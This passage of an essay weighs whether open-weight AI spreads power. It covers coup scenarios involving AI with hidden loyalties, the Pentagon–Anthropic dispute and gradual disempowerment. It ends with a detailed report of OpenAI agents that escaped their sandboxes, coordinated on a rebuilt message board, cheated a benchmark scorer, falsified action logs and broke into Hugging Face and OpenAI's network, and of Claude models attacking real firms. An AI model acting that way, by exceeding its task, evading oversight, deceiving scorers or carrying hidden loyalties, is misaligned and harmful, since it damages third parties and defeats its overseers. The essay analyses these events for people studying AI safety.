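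Suppliers could have this influence without meaning to. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought that nearly all the models leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw a lean. The study measured perception, and a person can see bias in an accurate answer. But if the respondents were right, eight competing companies had produced much the same slant, so having several suppliers doesn't guarantee the variety that LeCun wants. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant. A company that wants to be fair can use such an instruction, but the result also shows how easily a company can change what an assistant tells people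 about politics.

Good evidence now supports one step in LeCun's argument, that AI can persuade people. There is not yet good evidence for his prediction that people will get nearly all their information from AI assistants, or for the idea that companies would use that influence on purpose.

### Capture of the state

Seizing power illegally requires the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey the order to surround parliament, police have to arrest the opposition, and officials have to keep money and electricity flowing afterwards. Coups often fail because too many of these people refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in an established democracy.

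The paper "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three routes by which a small group could use AI to seize power. In the first, a head of government or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation, because the machines would be cheaper or better. By the time the leader gave an illegal order, nobody would be left whose refusal could stop it. In the second, the people who build AI systems train a hidden loyalty into, for example, military robots, which would pass every inspection but obey their makers once in service. In the third, a few people inside an AI company or a government have sole access to models far better than any others at cyberattacks, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and use that lead to gather power until they can take over.

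Nobody has staged such a coup, and all three routes depend on AI that is much more capable and more widely trusted than today's. The first also needs machines that can do the physical work of soldiers and police. This is the gravest of the outcomes that involve a deliberate seizure of power, but its likelihood depends mostly on forecasts that LeCun rejects and Zuckerberg accepts. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for hidden loyalties, access to the strongest systems for several institutions, and government purchases from several independent suppliers, none of which requires publishing weights.

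One weakness of this argument is that armies adopt new equipment slowly, and a parliament that saw machines replacing soldiers could require the machines to refuse illegal orders. But someone has to decide what a system will refuse to do, and in 2026 the US government and an AI company had a dispute over that question.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. It did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked for the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) stressed his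 support for using AI to defend democracies but would not give up the two exceptions.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already replied, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. Anthropic agreed that such decisions belonged to the military but said its exceptions concerned only broad kinds of use. On 27 February President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

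Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished a critic. According to Axios's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would hardly have done if it feared sabotage. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. That law applies to anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the judges in the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered the question to be "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal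 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The restrictions under the second law remain in force, though other parts of the government may still buy from Anthropic. The company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

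Anthropic's refusal looks very much like the kind of refusal that stops coups. A government wanted a tool without limits on surveillance, and its developer refused. An official who declines to spy on fellow citizens does the same thing on a smaller scale, and if AI takes over the official's work, the developer may be the only one left who can decline. Anthropic could refuse only because it controls its model. If the Pentagon had held the weights, it could have trained the restrictions away. Advocates of open weights who fear governments more than companies have to count this as a drawback.

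But the case also shows why they fear companies. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, who could drop the two limits next year or add others that the public would like less. Government lawyers said that a model is too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to check as it would check hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A military that can't inspect a system has some reason to worry about what its supplier built into it, and a supplier with worse motives could use that opacity to build in a hidden loyalty. Konwinski's remark about the Fable 5 episode, that "good intentions are not a governance system", applies equally to a company that limits surveillance.

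Anthropic's refusal was a check on the Pentagon only to the extent that other suppliers also refused, because the Pentagon remained free to look for a company with fewer scruples. The government also made refusal expensive. Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, asked the court to reconsider. They warned that the court was authorising governments "to punish any company that falls out of favor", and that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, a market dominated by a few companies makes it easier to capture a state, because a government that wants AI without limits has only those few to pressure.

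The dispute therefore supports both sides. A private company partly succeeded in checking state power, but suffered serious harm for doing so. The dispute was also a fight between two institutions, each with too little outside supervision, over which of them would set the limits.

### A slow loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a plot or a sudden leap in technology. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and perhaps more because these systems can't work without people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to pay people and make what people want. States need taxpayers, officials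 and soldiers, which has pushed rulers to provide schools and extend political rights.

Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all work. Companies that let it make decisions outcompete those that require human approval, so even reluctant managers go along. Wages shrink, and unless governments redistribute a great deal, consumers' choices have less influence on what companies produce. A government that taxes AI profits and uses AI systems as officials and soldiers has less reason to care what its citizens think. Culture also changes once AI systems write, select and recommend much of what people see. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that have grown rich from AI can pay for lobbying and campaigns to shape public opinion, then profit from the resulting policies.

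In the milder version, people live well, perhaps better than now, but no longer steer society. In the worse version, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that anyone would intend this, but they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The case is mostly theoretical, and its proponents acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that could do without its people's work. Oil states are a partial comparison. Several governments funded by oil need little tax revenue and allow their citizens few political rights, which fits the theory. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So existing institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens, at least for some decades and while it still needs them as workers and soldiers.

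*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable, because if millions of people lost their jobs, many would still have votes, and the unrest could well slow or stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitive pressure to spread faster than resistance, since a country or company that held back would lose ground to those that did not. That seems plausible for companies in a competitive market but is less obvious for large countries, which have often protected industries and jobs at considerable cost.

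The outcome described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, however likely, gives open-source accelerationists less support than it first seems to, because power need not end up with a few people. Kulveit and colleagues note that the usual debate is about AI concentrating power in a small group, and add that people might hand much of it to the AI systems themselves. Thousands of competing businesses, each with its own model, could bring that about, because competition forces each of them to rely on AI. Someone could accept every step of the paper's argument and conclude that AI should spread more slowly.

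### Whose power people fear

Some people outside the open-weights movement also fear concentrated power. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei said his greatest worry was that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression of their own people. He ranked the misuse of powerful models for cyber or biological attacks second, along with serious alignment problems. LeCun accuses Amodei of exaggerating danger to keep control, but both men rank a form of concentrated power as the greatest danger.

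Amodei doesn't think open weights matter much to his first worry. He wrote that the most dangerous model of all might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. Like Davidson and colleagues, he is describing a leadership that no longer needs its subjects' cooperation, but the one he describes is already in power.

His fear is reasonable but selective, because in that ranking he did not mention dominance by AI companies, including his own. He wants to keep democracies ahead, mainly through controls on chips, but this would also keep ahead the American companies that LeCun doesn't want to supply everyone's information. LeCun wants countries outside the United States and China to build on open models, but an authoritarian government could build on them too, so each man would accept more of the danger that the other fears most.

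Supporters and opponents of open weights sometimes agree about who should lead in AI. Zuckerberg and Amodei both want American companies to stay ahead of China. Davidson and colleagues worry about people inside the companies and governments that would be ahead. Someone who expects the worst abuses from Beijing will tolerate a few strong laboratories in California. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, people who expect them from Washington may not want any laboratory that a president can pressure.

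## Whether open weights spread power

Someone who fears a concentration of power, whether in Beijing, Washington or San Francisco, still needs a reason to think that publishing weights would reduce it. Premise 2 supplies that reason and determines r, the fraction of the harm that publishing prevents. Good evidence shows that people who use open-weight models benefit from them, but it is much less clear that they gain power relative to the most powerful companies and governments.

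### What users gain

The simplest gain is a lower price. Once weights are public, any company with the hardware can sell access to the model, which limits what the developer can charge. The House committees' report of November 2026 found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren (2026), who wrote about it for Lawfare. (A token is a fragment of a word, and sellers charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes.)

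A thirtyfold price gap is the extreme. In September, the best open model cost 30% as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Price per token also understates a model's cost if the model needs more tokens for the same job. Kimi K3 seems to need more, according to *On Kimi K3* by the blogger thezvi.

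Users of open weights are also harder to cut off. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic abruptly withdraw its Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3*. Customers who had built products on those models had no say, whereas a firm with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. The committees are deeply suspicious of Chinese models, but they acknowledged this attraction in a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash. They wrote that firms may want "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

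Firms can also adapt an open-weight model to their own needs. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that the owner of a closed model will build only a few products for particular jobs on top of it, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, while anyone can build and sell such products on top of open weights.

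A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to show its records to a supplier. Researchers can also look inside the model and keep a fixed copy so that others can repeat an experiment years later. Without the training data, though, they can't trace a bias in the model to its source.

Many people use open-weight models. The committees used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens Americans requested there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Across all countries, Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's traffic had almost tripled since January to nearly 60%, according to Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. On Hugging Face, people have published more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from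 Meta's and Google's models combined, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*.

The committees warned that OpenRouter's figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, since companies that run a model themselves don't appear in them. But the figures could also overstate it, because people who use a marketplace are looking for a bargain, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Even on OpenRouter, closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, Tom's Hardware reports, though that share may have fallen since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year.

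Customers use open-weight models for a great deal of work but still spend most of their money on closed ones. If the cheaper models were perfect substitutes, revenue from closed models would already have collapsed. Customers evidently think the best models are worth paying for, at least for some tasks.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the capability gap between closed and open-weight models with an index that combines many test results on one scale. It earlier found that open-weight models took three months on average to match a closed model's score, a gap of about seven points. For the period since January 2026, it found a gap of four months and eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

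Epoch AI published the second figure in May, before Kimi K3. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured later models on a different index. For each, he counted the days between the publication of its weights and the release of the first public closed model that scored as high.

| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the earlier analysis | 3 months | Epoch AI |
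| Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can finish, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Kimi K3 when its weights came out, July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out, 4 November | 64 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 3 December | 177 days | Raschka |

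The two figures for K3.1 Pro differ because the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The gap is therefore smallest when measured on the day an open model is released. Raschka's figures do not show a steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and K3 was 95 days behind.

Opinions on K3 differed more than the index scores suggest. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that it had cut the gap, previously six to nine months, to three to five months. The blogger thezvi put the gap at four months at least and probably six, because he expected K3 to do worse in practice than on tests. The gap also varies by skill. It is six to seven months on tests of cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and about seven on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Raschka adds that laboratories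 may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap between outsiders and a leading laboratory's own staff is probably wider than any of these figures.

Mozilla's estimate of the lag is based on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can finish in half its attempts. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can finish tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and small errors in the two fitted curves would change that date a great deal.

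### What it takes to run Kimi K3

All of these comparisons use models at full size, which most people can't run. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to both Moonshot and Nvidia (2026). At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. The file Moonshot published is a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), partly because the number format also stores scaling factors. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised sub-networks, at a time, but the choice changes from token to token, so all of them have to be in fast memory.

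Nvidia tested K3 on eight GB300 accelerators, which are AI processors with 288 gigabytes of memory each. Five could just hold 1.4 terabytes, but the published file needs six. Eight provide about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on.

Rental prices vary with the contract and the market. At an assumed $5 an hour for each accelerator, eight would cost about $350,000 for a year of continuous use. Mozilla's configuration for serving K3 lists 64 or more accelerators, and 64 would cost about $2.8 million a year at the same price.

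Hardly any household could pay $350,000 a year, but many universities, companies and public agencies could. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so publishing a near-frontier model makes it available for roughly a thousandth of the cost of training one. This spreads power from perhaps a dozen organisations to many thousands.

Most of those thousands would still do better to buy access from a host. Willison found seven hosts on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them charging Moonshot's own price of $15 per million tokens written. At that rate, a server that costs $40 an hour has to write about 2.7 million tokens an hour, or 740 a second, around the clock before it is cheaper than a host. The figure is lower for users who send long prompts, since hosts charge for those too. Hosts can watch their customers and turn them away, much as a closed developer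 can. But a customer who dislikes one host can go to another, and if every host refuses, the customer can rent the hardware.

Smaller models need much less hardware. A compressed version of Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single accelerator. But smaller models are also much less capable. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one accelerator scored 23 points below. K3 trailed by only three points.

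### Who has the compute

Since the best open models need so much hardware, the distribution of compute largely determines who benefits from them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, collects figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI processor clusters and China has about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres that offer such processors. Gomes therefore considers open weights one of the most practical ways for poorer countries to have AI of their own, usually in smaller versions that run on ordinary servers. He doesn't think falling prices will end their dependence, because a country that buys cheap access from a foreign provider still sends its data abroad and still can't train a model.

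*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the leaders tend to stay ahead. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance, so more people can afford that level (the "access effect"). The largest investors use the same improvements to train better models (the "performance effect"). As a result, whoever has the most compute tends to get each new capability first and can then use it on a larger scale.

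Moonshot AI is an example of the performance effect. It says that design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2. It could presumably have used the improvement to match K2 with about 40% of the compute, but it chose to train the largest open-weight model in the world.

Publishing weights strengthens the access effect, because outsiders don't have to pay for training. But the developer still has the model before anyone else. An early version of K3 did most of the Moonshot team's kernel optimisation (kernels are the core routines that run on AI chips) while outsiders were still using older models. Moonshot then sold access to K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights.

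Differences in computing power remain after a model's weights are published. An organisation with eight accelerators can run one copy of K3, while a company with 80,000 can run 10,000 copies and use them for research, sales or lobbying. Even Moonshot had too little compute to meet demand for K3 and had to temporarily stop accepting new customers, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*.

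How much this matters depends on what people use a model for. Someone who wants a contract translated or a cassava leaf diagnosed needs a model that is good enough, and loses nothing if a rich company has a better one. In a lawsuit, an election or a cyberattack, the outcome depends on who has the better model and can run more copies of it. Open weights let many people do more than they could before, but do little to narrow the gaps between competitors.

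Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) are more critical in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, published in Nature. They accept that people can inspect, reuse and extend open models. But a company also needs data, compute and a way to reach customers, and a few large technology companies dominate all three. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that companies' talk of openness can help entrench it.

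They wrote before the Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026, which make part of their conclusion look too strong. Moonshot, founded in 2023, began with a closed model that attracted little interest. It then switched to open weights, and its K3 model reached the front page of the New York Times, Interconnected reports. Openness helped a newcomer break into a market led by a few American companies. But Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, so it still relied on established firms.

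### Who decides what gets released

People who rely on open weights depend on whoever publishes the next model. Meta supplied much of the world until it became more cautious in 2025, and Chinese laboratories took over. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the House committees found no American open-weight model with the "price and performance the market demands". Amazon published Ergo eleven days after the committees' report, but it was about three months behind K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka's figures.

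Cursor's developer, Anysphere, is an example of this dependence. It based its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Nobody can take K2.5 away from Anysphere, so it can choose when to switch. It is much better off than a customer whose closed model is withdrawn. But it needs a new base model every few months to keep up, and only a handful of companies can supply one.

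Governments could interrupt the supply of new open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, while Washington was preparing measures against Chinese AI companies. The committees have since proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work. In either case, people would keep the copies they had, but those copies would become less useful as closed models improved.

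K3's licence gives governments another means of control. According to Interconnected, nearly all cloud companies are big enough that the licence requires them to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. It cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks American courts might not let the government ban the use of weights that people download, because a download may count as information. The government can more easily forbid a contract, because it is a business transaction. Moonshot probably also takes a share of what the hosts earn. If so, that may be why most of them charge the same price as Moonshot, and it limits the competition that is supposed to make open models cheap.

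Some open-weight developers may also depend on the closed laboratories they compete with. In July the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale. The blogger thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but explains only part of its quality. The more distillation contributed, the more open models rely on closed laboratories to advance the frontier, and the more easily those laboratories can slow them down by guarding their outputs.

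Distribution is becoming more concentrated too. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face*. Nvidia has a good reason to keep the promise, since people who download models need chips to run them. But it has a reason to favour models that run best on its chips, and it could do so through search results or default settings without deleting anything. Other sites can copy the files, but attracting Hugging Face's users would be harder.

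The committees seem to have concluded that the market will not supply American open weights on its own. They want a national programme that offers developers public compute, shared testing and lawful access to American frontier models for training, and that uses government purchases to create demand. This would reduce dependence on Chinese companies and on Meta's changing policy, but it would also give the US government a say in which open models exist.

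### Training a model together

LeCun's remedy for dependence on a few publishers is Project Tapestry, which aims to train a shared model without pooling the participants' data. The usual technique for this is federated training. Each participant starts with the same weights, trains its copy on its own data, and sends back only the changes to the weights. A coordinator averages the changes and sends everyone the updated model, and the cycle repeats. A national library could help train the shared model on its archive without the archive leaving the country.

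The method has known difficulties. Sending 1.4 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, so participants have to do a lot of training between exchanges. The more they train, the further their copies drift apart and the less useful the average becomes. Changes to weights can also reveal something about the data behind them, so participants with sensitive records need extra protection. The group still needs as much total compute as a single developer would, and probably more. It also has to agree on how much each participant's data should count, which is a political question when the participants are countries.

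Unlike ordinary publication, however, joint training would teach the participants how to make the next version and prevent any single company from ending the project. Its success would depend on whether the shared model came close enough to the frontier for people to want it. In Raschka's comparison of December 2026, the leading Chinese and American open-weight models each came from a single company.

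### The comparison with Linux

Advocates often answer worries about cost by pointing to Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. LeCun cited the same history in his UN speech. A letter on open-weight models that Microsoft (2026) published credits open-source software with creating "a shared foundation of knowledge" on which American companies built. Volunteers and rival companies have maintained Linux, although experts once doubted that they could maintain something so complex.

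Linux grew because a programmer with an ordinary computer could fix a fault and send in the correction, which then became part of everyone's copy. Model weights don't improve this way. People can fine-tune their own copies, as the 113,000 derivatives of Qwen show, but nobody has a reliable method for combining thousands of such changes into a better general model. The next big improvement usually comes from a new training run, which one organisation pays for. Volunteers could keep Linux going even if every company that now contributes to it stopped. If Moonshot and its few rivals stopped publishing, people could keep using and adapting K3.1 Pro, but they could not train its successor.

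Dependence on rich companies doesn't by itself settle whether open weights spread power, because Linux also has rich sponsors. Companies such as IBM and Intel have long paid programmers to work on Linux, since a free operating system makes their own products more useful. Nvidia has the same reason to pay for open models, and Meta had a similar one when it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI. But the sponsors of Linux share the cost of one system, and each can leave without doing much harm. A developer of open weights usually bears the whole cost of its own model, so its users suffer if its strategy changes.

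The history of Linux is also less reassuring about power than the comparison suggests. Linux ended the dominance of companies that sold expensive server software, but Amazon and Google then used it to build some of the most powerful businesses in the world. Anyone can copy the core code of Google's Android, which is based on Linux, but phone makers that want Google's app store have to accept Google's terms. Free software made one layer of the industry competitive, and profits and control moved to the layer above. Widder and colleagues expect something similar in AI, and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face suggests they may be right.

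### Which concentrations open weights reduce

Open weights do the most to counter market dominance, the mildest of the four outcomes that advocates fear. Customers whose work needs only a model from a few months ago now have a cheap alternative that nobody can withdraw, and small companies can build products without paying to train a model. Suppliers of closed models therefore have less room to raise prices or impose terms on these customers. They still have power over customers who need the best model available. Dominance of compute may even grow, because everyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips.

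Open weights reduce control over what people read and hear only if someone uses them to offer a different assistant. A newspaper, a university or a small country could now afford to adapt an open model, which was impossible when only a few companies had capable models. But people would still have to choose the new assistant over the one already on their phone, and publishing weights doesn't make that more likely. New assistants might also be less varied than LeCun hopes. Americans saw much the same political slant in the models of eight competing companies, and a model distilled from one of those would probably inherit it. Rogin and Frankel suggest that Chinese models could spread Beijing's political assumptions in the same way. Users of a closed assistant can only instruct it to avoid such a slant, but users with the weights can also try to train the slant out.

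Open weights are a weak defence against the capture of a state. If a coup depends on sole access to far better models, a public model that trails by three months narrows the lead, but a government with tens of thousands of accelerators would still have a large advantage over an opposition with eight. Having several independent suppliers would make a hidden loyalty in a model less dangerous, and open weights help to provide them. But Yeni Şafak reports that the House committees warn Chinese models may acquire functions that ordinary security tests miss, so access to the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will find such a loyalty. Open weights also remove the kind of check that Anthropic placed on the Pentagon, since a ruler can download a model and train it not to refuse.

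Open weights could well speed up the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. That loss happens because employers and governments find AI cheaper than people, and open weights make AI cheaper. A small business that would never have bought an expensive closed model can replace a clerk with a free open model. If ordinary people owned enough compute to earn a living from their own models, they would keep some economic influence, but open weights do not come with the hardware to run them.

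## Whether AI could escape human control, and whether many systems would check one another

As employers and governments hand more work to AI, it matters more whether people can still correct or stop it. Premise 3 is that loss of control is unlikely, or that engineers can prevent it. LeCun believes both, while Zuckerberg relies on many AI systems to check one another. Until 2026 the two sides argued mostly from theory and laboratory experiments. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave both sides a real case to argue about.

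### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the facts come from two documents published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own account. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after six days at OpenAI.

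Agents are models that work through long tasks by themselves. OpenAI runs them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in most tests are meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. In May 2026 agents in training found that they could use a shared internal service for installing software to leave notes for one another and get online. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how much the team's May findings mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing.

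The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses on its public products, to see everything the models could do. Some of the tasks had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the break-in.

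On 8 July agents that were stuck rebuilt the message board, and over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had a cheat that produced the right code for any task. But they had read the research paper behind the benchmark, and expected a second check on how they got the code. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the cheat would have worked. They spent days looking for a way round the check they expected, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

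The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The agents then worked their way into OpenAI's own network, until a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests.

These models write out their reasoning before they act. METR's team had about 1,300 records of this reasoning and relied heavily on AI tools, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read them. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined because it might help the other agents. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of finishing. At least 20% of the agents explored ways to falsify the record of their actions,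 and about 7% falsified it in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

A minority refused to take part. One agent first reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as permission and carried on.

### Obedience or misalignment

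LeCun told Forlini that incidents like this one were "totally preventable" because the agents had done what people asked and the sandboxes were bad. Several experts who worry more about AI than he does partly agree. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, also thinks the system set itself no high-level goal and only tried to cheat on a test, though he expects more such incidents.

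Bengio drew the opposite lesson, writing that agents are willing to cheat and deceive in pursuit of goals nobody intended, as controlled tests had shown for months, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, replied that software has only the purposes its developers' choices give it. She thinks that calling an agent reckless shifts blame away from the company that failed to contain it. The blogger thezvi also blames OpenAI, but mainly for how it trained the model. Zvi argues in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that an AI fails when it attacks what it should know is a real target, whether or not the attack succeeds. OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

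LeCun is largely right about the containment. OpenAI put agents it meant to keep apart on a shared service that was never built to separate its users, ignored warning signs for weeks, and didn't turn on monitoring it already had. But he is wrong that the agents did "exactly" what people asked. Their task was to break into the software OpenAI had given them. An agent that writes that its instructions don't cover Hugging Face and then attacks it has, by its own account, gone beyond its instructions.

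The agents were therefore misaligned. OpenAI could stop them once it knew what was happening, so this was not a full loss of control, but for eleven days the only people who could have stopped them didn't know. Dignum's point holds either way, since a company can be to blame both for failing to contain a system and for training it badly.

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents were obeying rather than rebelling. Its author had earlier proposed a test of real agency: whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values. Some of these agents did refuse requests from other agents on ethical grounds, but they did not refuse the task OpenAI had set, so whether they passed the test is debatable. The answer matters little for safety, because an agent that breaks into other companies out of excessive devotion to its task does the same damage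 as one with plans of its own.

### What would separate the readings

If bad sandboxes explain the break-in, any capable model would have done the same in that setting, and better containment would end the problem. If training explains it, models trained differently would behave differently there, and some of the behaviour would persist with better containment.

Anthropic unintentionally ran something close to this experiment when it left internet access open in the sandboxes for a set of cybersecurity tests. This affected 141,006 runs by Zvi's account, and in three cases Claude models broke into real companies. Zvi reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased Anthropic model both recognised that their targets were real, but only the unreleased model stopped. The sandbox had the same flaw both times, so it can't account for the difference. But three cases are very few, and the targets differed.

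| Question | If bad sandboxes explain it | If training explains it | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do ordinary safeguards stop it? | Almost entirely | Only partly | It became over 100 times rarer in OpenAI's tests |
| Did it grow during training? | Not necessarily | Yes, because training rewarded it | Rule-breaking rose during a run that helped produce the main model |
| Do agents stop when they see that a target is real? | Usually | Depends on the model | Most of OpenAI's went on; one of Anthropic's stopped |
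| Would they do worse harm? | Unlikely | Possibly | METR's investigation did not cover it |

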